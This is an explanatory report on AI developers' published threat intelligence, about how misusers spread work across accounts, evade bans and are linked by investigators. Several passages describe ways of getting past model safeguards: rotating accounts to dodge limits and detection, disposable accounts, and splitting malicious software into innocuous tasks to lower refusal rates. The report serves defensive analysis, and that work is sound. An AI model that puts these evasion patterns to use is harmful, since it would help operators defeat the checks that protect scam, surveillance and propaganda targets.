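# Account networks and ban evasion in AI developers' threat intelligence reports

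## What AI developers' threat reports are and how account bans work

In a threat report, an AI developer publicly describes misuse that it found on its own service and acted against. OpenAI and Microsoft published the first ones in February 2024, and Google and Anthropic followed in 2025. The cases concern government hackers, covert propagandists, romance scammers, spyware vendors and others who used models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Most cases end with the developer banning accounts, which means closing them because their users broke the rules. The operator (the person, team or organisation behind one or more accounts) can evade bans by opening a new account afterwards, or by spreading the work beforehand over so many accounts that losing a few does little harm.

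### From one joint disclosure to a regular series

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) and Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024), both published on 14 February 2024, named five hacking groups with ties to governments. The groups were Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon from China, Crimson Sandstorm from Iran, Emerald Sleet from North Korea, and Forest Blizzard, which Microsoft links to a unit of Russian military intelligence.

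Microsoft's security staff already tracked more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them working for states, and knew some of the servers and other infrastructure these groups used. Microsoft told OpenAI what activity it had seen from that infrastructure, and OpenAI then looked for misuse on its own platform. The groups had mostly used the models to translate, look things up, fix code and draft text for phishing emails. Microsoft saw no particularly novel attack methods in this activity, and OpenAI judged that its models gave hackers only limited help beyond what other public tools offered. OpenAI terminated the accounts it had identified, but neither company said how many there were.

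Microsoft also committed to disabling the accounts of such groups, notifying other AI providers when it sees a group using their models, exchanging information with others in the field, and telling the public what it has done. OpenAI made similar promises but would publish only "when warranted", so the developer chooses which cases the public hears about.

OpenAI turned the disclosure into a series. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), published in May, covered five campaigns to sway public opinion while hiding who was behind them. In October, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) counted more than 20 operations disrupted since January. A year later, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025) put the total since February 2024 at over 40 networks. In 2026 OpenAI published a broad set of cases in February,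 then narrower reports in June, August and October. The October report, 32 months after the first disclosure, covered a Russian operation behind a fake think-tank and an Iranian one behind invented journalists. OpenAI again gave no number of accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

Google's series comes from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, the team that studies hackers for the whole company. It began in January 2025 and continued with Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) that November. The latest issue, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), dates from 16 November 2026. Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, is much longer and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and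 August 2026. Its subjects include hacking, fraud, surveillance, weapons and "illicit distillation", Anthropic's term for covertly collecting a model's answers in bulk to train another model.

Anthropic warns that its cases are the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. Case studies can cover only a tiny fraction of the accounts it bans, which numbered 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 alone. A published case is therefore good evidence that operators use a given method, but poor evidence of how many do.

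### What a developer can see

An AI developer holds roughly the same records as any online service, plus the conversations. It sees what a user entered at sign-up, how the user pays, and the network address that requests come from, which usually points to a country. OpenAI tells customers in a help page, *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, that paying with a method from a country outside its list of supported countries will get them blocked. Anthropic found covert influence operators using foreign phone numbers to disguise where they were.

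Prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers often reveal much more about an account's users than the sign-up form does. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two cases. In the first, users in China asked ChatGPT to polish their own work reports, which set out their team's aims, its plans for backup accounts on social media and its study of how Facebook detects fakes. OpenAI concluded that the users were probably a social media team at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. In the second, the vocabulary of the prompts suggested that the users were connected with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they belonged to. An Iranian hacking group also exposed itself when it asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of its control server and an encryption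 key. Google used the mistake to disrupt the wider campaign.

AI developers have limited visibility into what happens outside their own services. OpenAI describes AI companies as holding an intermediate position, because operators generally come to a model after acquiring email addresses and social media accounts but before releasing a finished post or piece of malware. Email and internet providers see the earlier stage, and social media platforms see the later one. Anthropic says it loses visibility into an influence operation once the operation goes live, and then depends on public research, data from other companies and press reports.

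A developer also misses whatever the operator makes with other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traced social media posts to ChatGPT accounts, but the posts promoted a fake institute whose website was full of articles that did not come from ChatGPT. Most of the articles OpenAI sampled were copies of real academic and policy writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) described users, apparently in China, who had also used or tried to use another American developer's model. For the same reason, a developer can see a banned operator's requests stop on its own service but cannot directly see whether the operator has switched to a competitor's model or to one that runs on the operator's own machines, which is known as displacement.

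Google and Microsoft have a wider view because both sell email, cloud computing and security services and employ teams who track hackers across the internet. Their reports therefore combine evidence from their own AI services with evidence from elsewhere. Google states that its 2025 findings rest on the broader threat landscape, and one of its main cases is malware that Russian state hackers used against Ukraine. That malware sent its requests to a freely available model through Hugging Face, a site that hosts other people's models, so the case is evidence about how hackers use AI but not about bans from Gemini.

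### Accounts, organisations, networks and groups

The reports count several different things that are easy to confuse. An account is a single registration with the service. An organisation is a customer with members under it, such as a company whose staff share a subscription. Anthropic can act against either one. According to its help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, a user's own account may be in good standing while an organisation the user belongs to is on hold. Customers who build software on a model reach it through an API key, a secret string that lets a program send requests, which are billed to the key's owner. Google also writes of disabling "projects and accounts", where a project is the container for one customer's work on its cloud service.

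An account network is a set of accounts that a developer judges to be run by one operator or for one operation. OpenAI usually calls it a cluster. The grouping is an investigator's conclusion and can be wrong.

A named group is the level above a network. Anthropic numbers its groups with the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group, and the label can cover one person or several clusters of people. GTG-50029 is a French-speaking activist who hacked European political parties. GTG-50014 covers several clusters of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, who seem to work separately with their own tools. OpenAI prefers nicknames. In May 2024 it reported on a campaign by the Israeli company STOIC, which it called "Zero Zeno" after the founder of the Stoic school of philosophy. OpenAI specified that "technically we disrupted the activity,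 not the company."

Nobody can therefore work out the number of people from the number of accounts. For example, the group that Anthropic calls GTG-54002 used one Claude account. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency was behind it. The agency ran about 70 invented news sites, 70 matching X accounts and more than 250 other X accounts that posted comments. The sites carried at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

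*OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes an even wider gap between the size of a ban and the size of the operation. A Chinese law enforcement official kept something like a diary in ChatGPT about a campaign against dissidents abroad. OpenAI banned one user, but it estimated that the campaign involved hundreds of operators and thousands of fake social media accounts. Much of the campaign's content came from other tools.

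Counting accounts can also overstate the number of people involved. Anthropic lists rotating accounts among the habits of influence operators, so ten accounts may belong to one person. Often the reader cannot tell how many people are involved. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) summarises a romance scam in Indonesia that OpenAI described as a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. Chinese-speaking supervisors used the model to communicate with Indonesian workers, and the scammers were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. It is unclear how many employees shared how many logins. When a culprit uses a stolen API key, the account belongs to a victim.

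### The steps of a ban

The first step is detecting misuse. Developers run automated systems that look for signs of it in traffic, receive tips from outsiders, and use other companies' published findings to guide their searches. For example, Microsoft exposed a set of websites in August 2024 that it attributed to an Iranian influence operation, and OpenAI then found related activity on ChatGPT.

An investigation follows, at least in the cases that reach a threat report. The October 2025 issue of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes looking at patterns of behaviour instead of isolated exchanges, since it can be hard to tell a user's intent from a single exchange. Google describes a hacker linked to China who claimed to be taking part in a hacking contest, and notes that the same questions from a real contestant would have been harmless. OpenAI uses its own models to sort and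 translate the material, which has cut some steps from days to minutes, but it still relies heavily on human judgement.

The developer then acts. Anthropic, for example, may warn a user, suspend their access or terminate it. Banned users can no longer use the model, but Anthropic still lets them log in to delete their account and, with some restrictions, export their data.

A ban applies to an account, so keeping out the person depends largely on whether the developer then turns what it has learned into new detections. One form is a behavioural signature, a recurring pattern of use by which the developer can recognise the same operator on a new account. The other is a change to the safeguards that apply to everybody, which may block a returning operator's harmful requests even if the developer doesn't recognise the operator. Google, for example, uses its findings to improve its classifiers,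 the programs that flag harmful requests, and to train Gemini to refuse them.

Developers also share findings with other companies and sometimes with governments, which can reveal links between operations. In the Iranian case, after OpenAI shared its findings, Meta confirmed that the operation's Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two operations before. Sharing is also the only one of these steps that can help against an operator who moves to another company's service.

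One Anthropic case shows most of this sequence. A Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to produce propaganda for a local radio station. After a tip from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, Anthropic reviewed the activity and tied the user to an influence outfit that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group. It then removed the account and the organisation behind it, and built automated detections from the behaviour it had seen.

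A user who thinks a ban was a mistake can appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling in a form. Anthropic's safeguards staff then review the decision, and they reverse some bans.

### Region rules and the ordinary VPN user

Anthropic lists three grounds for banning an account, not all of which involve harm: repeated violations of its usage policy, violations of its terms of service, and creating an account from an unsupported location. The last ground enforces a rule that people may use the service only from listed countries. OpenAI has a similar rule, and its *ChatGPT Supported Countries* warns that using its services from elsewhere, or offering them to people elsewhere, may lead to a blocked or suspended account. China and Russia are both unsupported.

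OpenAI tightened enforcement in the summer of 2024. Slashdot's *OpenAI To Pull Plug on 'Unsupported' Nations Like China From July 9* quotes an email in which the company told customers that it had seen API traffic from an unsupported region and would take further measures to block it. Anthropic went further in September 2025, when *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended its regional restrictions to any company more than 50% owned by firms based in unsupported regions, wherever that company operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and that they might use Claude to build competing models. Anthropic also conceded that companies from restricted regions were still getting access, for instance through subsidiaries abroad.

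These rules give harmless people a reason to hide where they are. They usually do so with a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another computer so that the user appears to be elsewhere. OpenAI says the Chinese and Russian propagandists it banned in June and August 2026 used VPNs because it does not allow access from their countries. But a student in Moscow who wants help with an essay faces the same restriction and can also use a VPN. So can a traveller, since OpenAI warns that people who signed up in a supported country may have trouble logging in while visiting an unsupported one. An investigator can therefore infer very little about what someone is doing from their use of a VPN.

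Regional restrictions also affect what a ban can do. An operator in Shanghai has to disguise their location before sending a first prompt, so the disguise is already in place when the developer closes the account. Some people in unsupported countries instead buy access from a reseller, which sells use of a model through accounts it controls, often against the developer's terms. Banning one of those accounts may not affect the buyer.

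There are three questions to ask of the evidence. How do operators spread their activity over accounts, keys and intermediaries? Does a ban end an operation, slow it down, or push it to another model? How often do banned operators return to the same service? The last question is the hardest to answer, because a developer can count a return only if it recognises the returning operator.

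## How operators divide work among accounts: the published cases

OpenAI usually describes the size of a case only as "an account" or "a cluster". Anthropic gives numbers more often, but neither company usually explains who used which account for what. In the cases where they do, some operators have several accounts to hide a project or get around a usage limit, while many have them because they have several staff.

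### One person with many accounts

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that GTG-54006, one person in the Gaibandha district of Bangladesh, had rotated through 29 Claude accounts. The operator was producing fake news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, a party out of power since July 2024, although Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work. A script repeatedly asked Claude for a set of 15 headlines, 3 full stories and 15 descriptions for an image generator. The operator meant the output for videos and livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy.

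According to Anthropic, the operator rotated accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Developers cap how much an account can use in a given period, so each extra account raises the operator's total allowance. But this operator's usage was small. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image descriptions, which works out at about 100 runs of the script, or three to four per account if the operator spread them evenly. An operator willing to pay for a larger allowance would hardly have needed 29 accounts for that. Perhaps the operator wanted to avoid the cost, or cared more about concealment. Anthropic does not say whether the accounts were free.

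Rotation suited this job because no batch depended on the one before it. The script held all the instructions, so the operator lost nothing by moving to a new account, and a ban on one would have left 28 others. The weakness was that the same request, with output in the same fixed format, appeared on one account after another. Anthropic expects the operator to try again with new accounts and has built detections around these habits.

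OpenAI's June 2025 report (Nimmo and colleagues) describes a case it named ScopeCreep, in which a Russian-speaking malware developer signed up for ChatGPT with a temporary email address, held one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account and opened another. The malware was hidden in a fake copy of a popular video game add-on.

The malware developer asked a single programming question from each of these accounts and had finished with the account by the time OpenAI could ban it. An investigator who opened one would have found only that question. ChatGPT had no record of earlier work in a new account, so the developer had to explain the problem again each time. When the malware crashed, the developer pasted the code and error messages into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see the tools and the live servers that controlled infected computers.

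OpenAI found the accounts through its large-scale screening for hacking, banned them, and worked with the code-hosting provider to take the malware down. The campaign seemed to be at an early stage. Disposable accounts did not keep this malware developer from being detected, but the case can't show how often they succeed, because a developer who escaped notice would not appear in a threat report.

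In the October 2025 report, Nimmo and colleagues describe another Russian-speaking malware developer who did nearly the opposite. This developer kept a small number of ChatGPT accounts and worked on the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing. The developer wanted software that would steal passwords and control other people's computers, and had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. Keeping the accounts made it easier to continue earlier work, but it also left OpenAI a longer record of the project. OpenAI banned both developers but does not say how long either had lasted, so we can't tell from these two cases which approach is safer.

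Starting again on a new account may be getting easier. Anthropic found influence operators who kept their instructions in files and reused them almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. In GTG-84006, a network linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK, operators shared an AI agent whose memory files listed banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. An operator could use files like these to brief a new account in moments. But the same wording would then appear on both the old and new accounts, which could help the developer link them.

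### Work in harmless-looking pieces

Spreading work out can also keep the model from detecting the work's purpose. An Iranian operator whom Anthropic calls GTG-30006 used free Claude accounts across 16 organisations, each with a single user, to build spying software and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused the operator's openly malicious requests nine times out of ten. The operator had more success splitting projects into ordinary web-development tasks spread over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards were less consistent against these tasks but gives no refusal rate for them, so outsiders cannot tell how much splitting the work helped.

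Operators can get a model to complete separate parts of a harmful project because the harm often lies in combining them. Many legitimate programmers need a login page, or a page that changes with the visitor's country, so a request for only one of these gives the model little reason to refuse.

Splitting work across sessions hides the whole project from the model, and splitting it across accounts can also hide it from a reviewer looking at one account's history. Anthropic links the weaker refusals to the smaller sessions. Using the 16 organisations may therefore have done more to get the operator free usage and limit the effect of a ban than to get requests past Claude, though Anthropic doesn't give the operator's reasons.

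Members of GTG-87001, a weapons-development group in northern Yemen, also spread their work over many sessions so that no single session revealed its full purpose, and they concealed what the software was for. They ran several copies of Claude at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Anthropic blocked many of their requests but not all. It does not say how many accounts the group had, and the method would work with one account.

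Some harmful work consists of tasks that each look innocent, even though no one deliberately divided it that way. In the GTG-27006 case, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents as part of an effort to get around European trade controls. Anthropic notes that each request was mundane in itself. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that a meaningful share of the threat activity OpenAI sees falls into this "gray zone" between innocent use and abuse.

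The October 2025 report also describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-speaking users worked on malware and phishing emails. Each account seemed to focus on one technical task, such as adapting browser extensions for Apple's app store, and many were active during the same short periods. The activity resembled that of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI could not confirm who was behind it.

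Anyone looking at just one of the Korean-language accounts might have seen ordinary software work, but Nimmo and colleagues don't claim that the work was divided to conceal it. A team of specialists working the same shift would leave much the same record as one person deliberately keeping jobs apart. In either case, the narrow hours hurt the operator because they make separate accounts look related.

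### Staff, departments and contractors

GTG-34007 covers 16 Claude accounts run by two units that Anthropic links to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit belonged to an organisation with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, which claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in a single year. The unit's users analysed 155,216 tweets with Claude's help and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to do its engineering work and produced a browser extension that harvested the identities of social media users. The units shared no code or personnel, but both fed their findings into one central case-management system, where a subject's file included their beliefs and criminal record.

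Anthropic does not say how many people used the 16 accounts. The simplest explanation is that employees had their own logins, and several smaller cases are consistent with that. Four accounts that produced material for Russian state media belonged to individual newsroom workers and contractors. Three Iranian propaganda accounts each belonged to someone working in or for a different institution. Anthropic traced another three accounts to a Chinese police analyst, a police academic and a local state security bureau.

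When an organisation's employees use separate accounts, it gets some protection even if it didn't plan to, because the developer may find one employee and miss the rest. But having more people also means more chances that someone will expose it. The Iranian propagandists disguised their location when they registered, then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their jobs were.

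Scam centres are run like staffed offices. In the three months before its October 2025 report, OpenAI banned networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Nimmo and colleagues describe users at the Myanmar centre who generated material for scams, organised work schedules, assigned desks and dormitory places, and managed accounts. Some also asked about the penalties for running online scams.

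OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes such a workplace in more detail. The network, based in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time. Some users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. The person using an account may therefore be a trafficking victim, and banning the account does not directly affect whoever runs the centre.

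The romance scam that OpenAI named Date Bait, which targeted Indonesian men, had departments called "Lead Generation", "Reception Team" and "Supervisor Team". Workers used ChatGPT to help them write to targets, and the operation used an API account to automate part of the conversation. The scammers divided the accounts partly by the kind of access each job needed, and nothing in the case suggests that they did so to avoid a ban.

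Other operators hire outsiders. In June 2025, Nimmo and colleagues described suspected North Korean schemes to get remote technology jobs under false identities. Core operators automated résumé writing and advertised for helpers, while probable contractors filled in job applications. In a campaign OpenAI called Trolling Stone, people in Pakistan, Armenia, Uruguay and probably elsewhere defended an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. They used some ChatGPT accounts to write articles and others to write comments on them, so that the campaign would look like a popular movement.

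Dividing work among people creates a weakness because they must communicate, and many of them use the model to do it, as the Date Bait supervisors did with their workers. In the job scheme, apparent contractors used the model to write messages asking the core operators about payment. The Pakistani user in Trolling Stone pasted in instructions for running the operation, which required each fake account to post 20 times a day, and a Russian-speaking user had a different set translated for a colleague of the Pakistani user. A developer can see from these messages how accounts relate to one another, even when the accounts have little in common.

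### Accounts with mostly ordinary use

In GTG-27005, a small group of Russian freelancers used Claude to develop software for a swarm of attack drones. Anthropic identified nine accounts associated with the group and found that members had used eight only for ordinary freelance work. They had created the accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but started the drone project in mid-May 2026. Anthropic judges that the group took on both civilian and military work and was not a Russian state entity, though its members claimed to have state funding.

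On these facts, the weapons work seems to have gone through a single account. Anthropic doesn't suggest that the other eight served as camouflage or spares, and freelancers need accounts for their other clients anyway. They could have served that purpose, though, since an account with months of normal use attracts less suspicion than a new one. The ordinary use also has a drawback for the group, because it ties the drone project to people with other jobs and customers.

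Much of the activity on accounts at the centre of an operation is also harmless. The Russians behind the fake think-tank that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and less to produce fake material, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). In Kenya, the operator whom Anthropic calls GTG-54004 used the same template to write political posts and to promote retail brands.

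The arrangement of accounts is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because honest users often have similar arrangements. A design agency with nine subscriptions would look much like the Russian freelancers with their eight ordinary accounts. A software company whose developers each handle one part of a product would resemble the Korean-language cluster, including its shared working hours. Someone who uses up a free allowance may open a second account, and someone who dislikes giving out personal details may sign up with a temporary email address to ask one question. Nearly all programming help deals with fragments of a program. Honest users with these habits must vastly outnumber malware developers, so an AI developer that banned people for the habits alone would mostly ban innocent people.

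In the published cases, the content of the work showed that the operations were harmful. The Bangladeshi operator described the output as fake news in the work itself, and the ScopeCreep developer asked for help with code that notified an attacker of each new victim. The number and timing of accounts helped to show the extent of an operation.

### Serious operations on a single account

Many of the most ambitious operations in the reports used just one known account. Two examples already described are the French agency behind about 70 fake news sites and the Chinese official with the diary. The table lists five more.

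| Operator | Use of the account | Scale of the operation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish technology company (GTG-84005) | Building a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia | About 1,000 fake X accounts; targeting in all 222 parliamentary constituencies | Anthropic |
| One person linked to UAE officials (GTG-84002) | A campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | About 300 fake influencer accounts; testimony written for the UN Human Rights Council | Anthropic |
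| Probable consultant to Mali's intelligence service (GTG-50027) | Designing a phone surveillance platform | About 25 million SIM cards on all three national networks | Anthropic |
| Probable Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor (GTG-54009) | Profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | A pilot project, with more than 255 invented social media accounts | Anthropic |
| Probable Russian influence operator ("No Bell") | Writing articles and posts about African politics | Articles on a range of African news sites under an apparently invented academic's name | OpenAI |

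One AI account is often enough because the model can write for any number of fake people. An operator who wants to look like a thousand citizens on a social network needs about a thousand accounts there, but can write all the posts from one AI account. In a case linked to the Russian propaganda network Rybar, OpenAI saw a user generate seven tweets with a single prompt and found six of them on six different X accounts. Cambodian scammers wrote the conversation for an entire WhatsApp investment group, including the "expert" and all the eager investors, then had ChatGPT translate it from Chinese in one block.

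Operators can be careful on one service and casual on another. The Chinese team that studied how Facebook detects fake accounts also planned to keep its social media accounts separate from one another, but OpenAI describes no comparable effort with the team's ChatGPT accounts.

An operator who works from one account keeps the instructions and drafts together and avoids repeated sign-ups, but the developer can see the whole operation at once. The UAE-linked operator loaded the same master file into hundreds of sessions, and the file named the senior officials who were to receive the work. A ban also removes everything the operator has on the service, although it may come too late. In Mali, for example, the finished surveillance platform ran on local models without Claude.

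The counts in these threat reports include only the accounts that the developer found. An operator listed with one account may have had others that went undetected, and the Bangladeshi operator had at least 29.

### State-linked and criminal operators

In these cases, state-linked operators' accounts usually correspond to employees, contractors or bureaus, and the operators put their effort into disguising their location and employer. The UAE and Mali cases show that a government project can also depend on one person with one login. Criminals vary more, from the ScopeCreep developer, who discarded each account after a single conversation, to scam centres that house large workforces in dormitories. Criminals also buy access through reseller account pools or use stolen keys, as do some state-linked users.

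The cases don't divide cleanly between state operators and ordinary criminals. GTG-30006, which used 16 single-user organisations, built tools for monitoring individuals in Iran, but Anthropic does not link the operator to a named agency. It is unclear whether the Korean-language developers worked for North Korea. The person with 29 accounts was, as far as anyone knows, a partisan using a script rather than a spy or an ordinary criminal.

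The type of work seems to explain the choice of accounts better than the type of operator does. Repetitive jobs, such as writing batches of fake headlines, are easy to move between accounts. Software that takes months to build is easier to develop on an account that keeps its history, unless the developer is willing to explain the project repeatedly. Talking to hundreds of victims requires many workers, who need logins. Anthropic says that an operation's technical sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI gives individuals abilities that once required a team. The number of accounts isn't a reliable indicator either, since one Bangladeshi operator had more than two Iranian security units combined.

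## How investigators tie accounts to one operator

Before Anthropic could report that one person in Bangladesh had 29 Claude accounts, it had to link the accounts to each other. Threat reports usually give such conclusions with only part of the evidence for them.

Linking several accounts to one operator is also different from identifying that operator. Patrick Warren, an economist at Clemson University who studied Russian troll accounts, said in The Moscow Times' *Twitter Says Troll Accounts Linked to Russia Were Actually Venezuelan, Revises Data* (2019) that coordination between Twitter accounts was fairly easy to spot but hard to attribute to anyone in particular, even with all of Twitter's private data.

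### Network addresses and sign-up details

Two accounts that send requests from the same network address may have the same operator. The match is stronger evidence when fewer other people use that address. A shared address is good evidence if it belongs to a server that one person rents. It is weaker evidence if it belongs to an office, a university, a mobile network or a commercial VPN's exit node (the computer that sends out its customers' traffic), because many strangers share those addresses.

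Developers often say only that accounts shared "infrastructure", which could mean any of these. OpenAI's *Vixen and Keyhole Panda* (2025), for example, describes ChatGPT accounts that used infrastructure related to two known Chinese hacking groups.

An email address is much more specific evidence, because strangers seldom share a mailbox. Nimmo and colleagues describe a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that wrote phishing emails. At least one user had registered with an address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which two security firms, Volexity and Proofpoint, had already tied to a hacking group. The address is strong evidence about that one account, but investigators need separate evidence to link the other accounts in the cluster.

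### Reused documents and matching posts

Text can connect accounts that have no technical traces in common. The operators in GTG-84006, the MEK-linked network, did not share account infrastructure, but Anthropic found the same playbook in all their workspaces, along with repeated references to MEK's leadership and the phrase "per our contract". The operators also replaced the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with MEK's own version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". At least four of the people involved worked for official media outlets of MEK's political wing. Anthropic thought the network was probably centrally directed but could not verify the degree of control, so the documents are better evidence that the operators belonged to one organisation than that one person directed them.

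A document reused across accounts is a strong link between them only if it is rare. Thousands of unrelated people may copy a prompt from a public website, but few outsiders would have an organisation's internal manual.

Investigators also search social media for text that a model has produced. In the Rybar case, OpenAI found exact matches on X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to the Russian network. Several identical comments are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the matching text almost certainly came from ChatGPT. The accounts also seemed to post material from other sources, and OpenAI could not confirm how the ChatGPT text reached them. The ChatGPT user might have run the accounts or supplied text to the people who did.

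Even a short phrase can help link accounts if it is unusual enough. The Chinese law enforcement official who kept a diary in ChatGPT mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall", which published dissidents' personal details. The same name appeared in the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied in 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda campaign.

### What users reveal and what others report

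Some users tell the model who they are. In one surveillance case, a user said they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. A few workers in the Date Bait romance scam gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. Remarks like these are fairly credible because the user has a practical reason to give the model accurate information.

However, operators also routinely invent identities, which their own language can contradict. Users in OpenAI's Silver Lining Playbook case drafted emails from a supposed consultancy in Hong Kong, but wrote their prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China. The Russians behind a fake Israeli institute asked ChatGPT to remove wording that might mark them as Russian speakers. Their website still called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light,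 according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*.

Internal reports can also be misleading, because employees want to impress their bosses. CNA reported that operators in the Russian operation OpenAI exposed in October 2026 asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. An account's work reports may therefore be good evidence of whom the user works for but poor evidence of how much the organisation has done.

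Investigators can use outside tips to decide where to look. OpenAI began investigating the "No Bell" account, which wrote articles about African politics, after receiving a lead from Meta. OpenAI told Anthropic about a returning operator on OpenAI's service, which led Anthropic to the Kenyan political campaign GTG-54004. Published reports can also provide leads. After Anthropic described an influence operation in early 2025, OpenAI linked it to the operator of "A2Z", a campaign that OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

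### Three investigations of Chinese accounts

GTG-14021 covers three accounts Anthropic traced to a Chinese police analyst, a police academic and a local state security bureau. The analyst's unit monitored public sentiment, queried a government surveillance database and sent daily reports to supervisors. The academic identified ten private citizens for police "control", which could mean interrogating them or stopping them from filing a petition. The bureau wrote daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

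Anthropic discloses two links between the three users. All three worked on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent, and two of the cases (Anthropic doesn't say which) shared a commercial VPN exit node. Neither link is strong, because security offices all over China do stability maintenance and Claude users there probably share the few VPNs that work. The shared label seems to mark a group of related cases, not one person with three accounts. Anthropic was still investigating the full extent of the activity when it published and may have had other evidence.

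The operation Anthropic calls GTG-14022 turned 15 to more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings for Chinese officials. It scored each article for political sensitivity and followed fixed wording rules, such as changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities". Anthropic found a second group of accounts through infrastructure shared with the first and concluded with high confidence that the same actor ran both. It had only medium confidence that the actor was a contractor with government clients.

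Anthropic was thus more confident that the accounts belonged together than about who owned them. It doesn't describe the shared infrastructure, so readers can't tell whether it was a private server or another commercial VPN. The operator also had a detailed manual and standard formats for the briefings. These would be a good second link between the two groups of accounts if both used them, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did.

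The two operations used similar prompts. The bureau in GTG-14021 wrote a manual with a prompt telling Claude to play an intelligence analyst serving the state, and the operator in GTG-14022 told Claude to play a "senior emergency public opinion analyst" for the Chinese government. Anthropic still tracks the operations under separate numbers. People who write for the same kind of official are likely to write similar prompts even if they work separately.

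OpenAI's report of June 2026 covers two sets of ChatGPT accounts. Users in the first, "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans who blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. Users in the second, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons against American trade and technology policy. OpenAI connected the second set to a group of X accounts whose supposed owners falsely complained that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data.

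None of the accounts making this complaint seemed to have posted text from ChatGPT, so OpenAI relied on their public behaviour. These accounts repeatedly amplified X accounts that did post the campaign's text. Once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. This could have been a coincidence if ordinary users had also quoted the post, so OpenAI checked every account that had. All of them looked fake. They were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X appeared to have suspended them independently. OpenAI judged that the two groups were probably part of one network.

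An X account that posted one of the campaign's cartoons of President Trump had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos. Accounts from an earlier Chinese operation, which OpenAI calls "Nine-emdash Line", had shared the same images. OpenAI said this overlap was not enough to establish a connection conclusively. Anyone can copy an image from X, and Chinese influence operators often reuse material from past campaigns. Nimmo and colleagues had been similarly cautious about "Nine-emdash Line" itself, which resembled Spamouflage, because they found no technical links between the two.

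A shared target is weak evidence of a single operator. Users in "Data Center Bandwagon" asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident known online as Teacher Li. The official with the diary described harassing Li, and GTG-14021 monitored Li's X account. Li is a prominent critic of the Chinese government, so several agencies and contractors could easily have targeted Li independently.

### Combining clues with Bayes' rule

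Investigators rarely have one decisive clue, but they can combine several using Bayes' rule. Before considering the evidence, they estimate the odds that two accounts share an operator. For each clue, they multiply the odds by how many times more likely that clue is if the accounts share an operator than if they don't.

In an example with invented numbers, the odds that two accounts have the same operator start at 1 to 10,000. The investigator finds that the accounts share a VPN exit, which is 20 times more likely if they have the same operator. The odds rise to 20 to 10,000, or 1 to 500, a probability of about 0.2%. Then the investigator finds an identical rare template on both accounts, which is 5,000 times more likely if they have the same operator. The odds rise to 5,000 to 500, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

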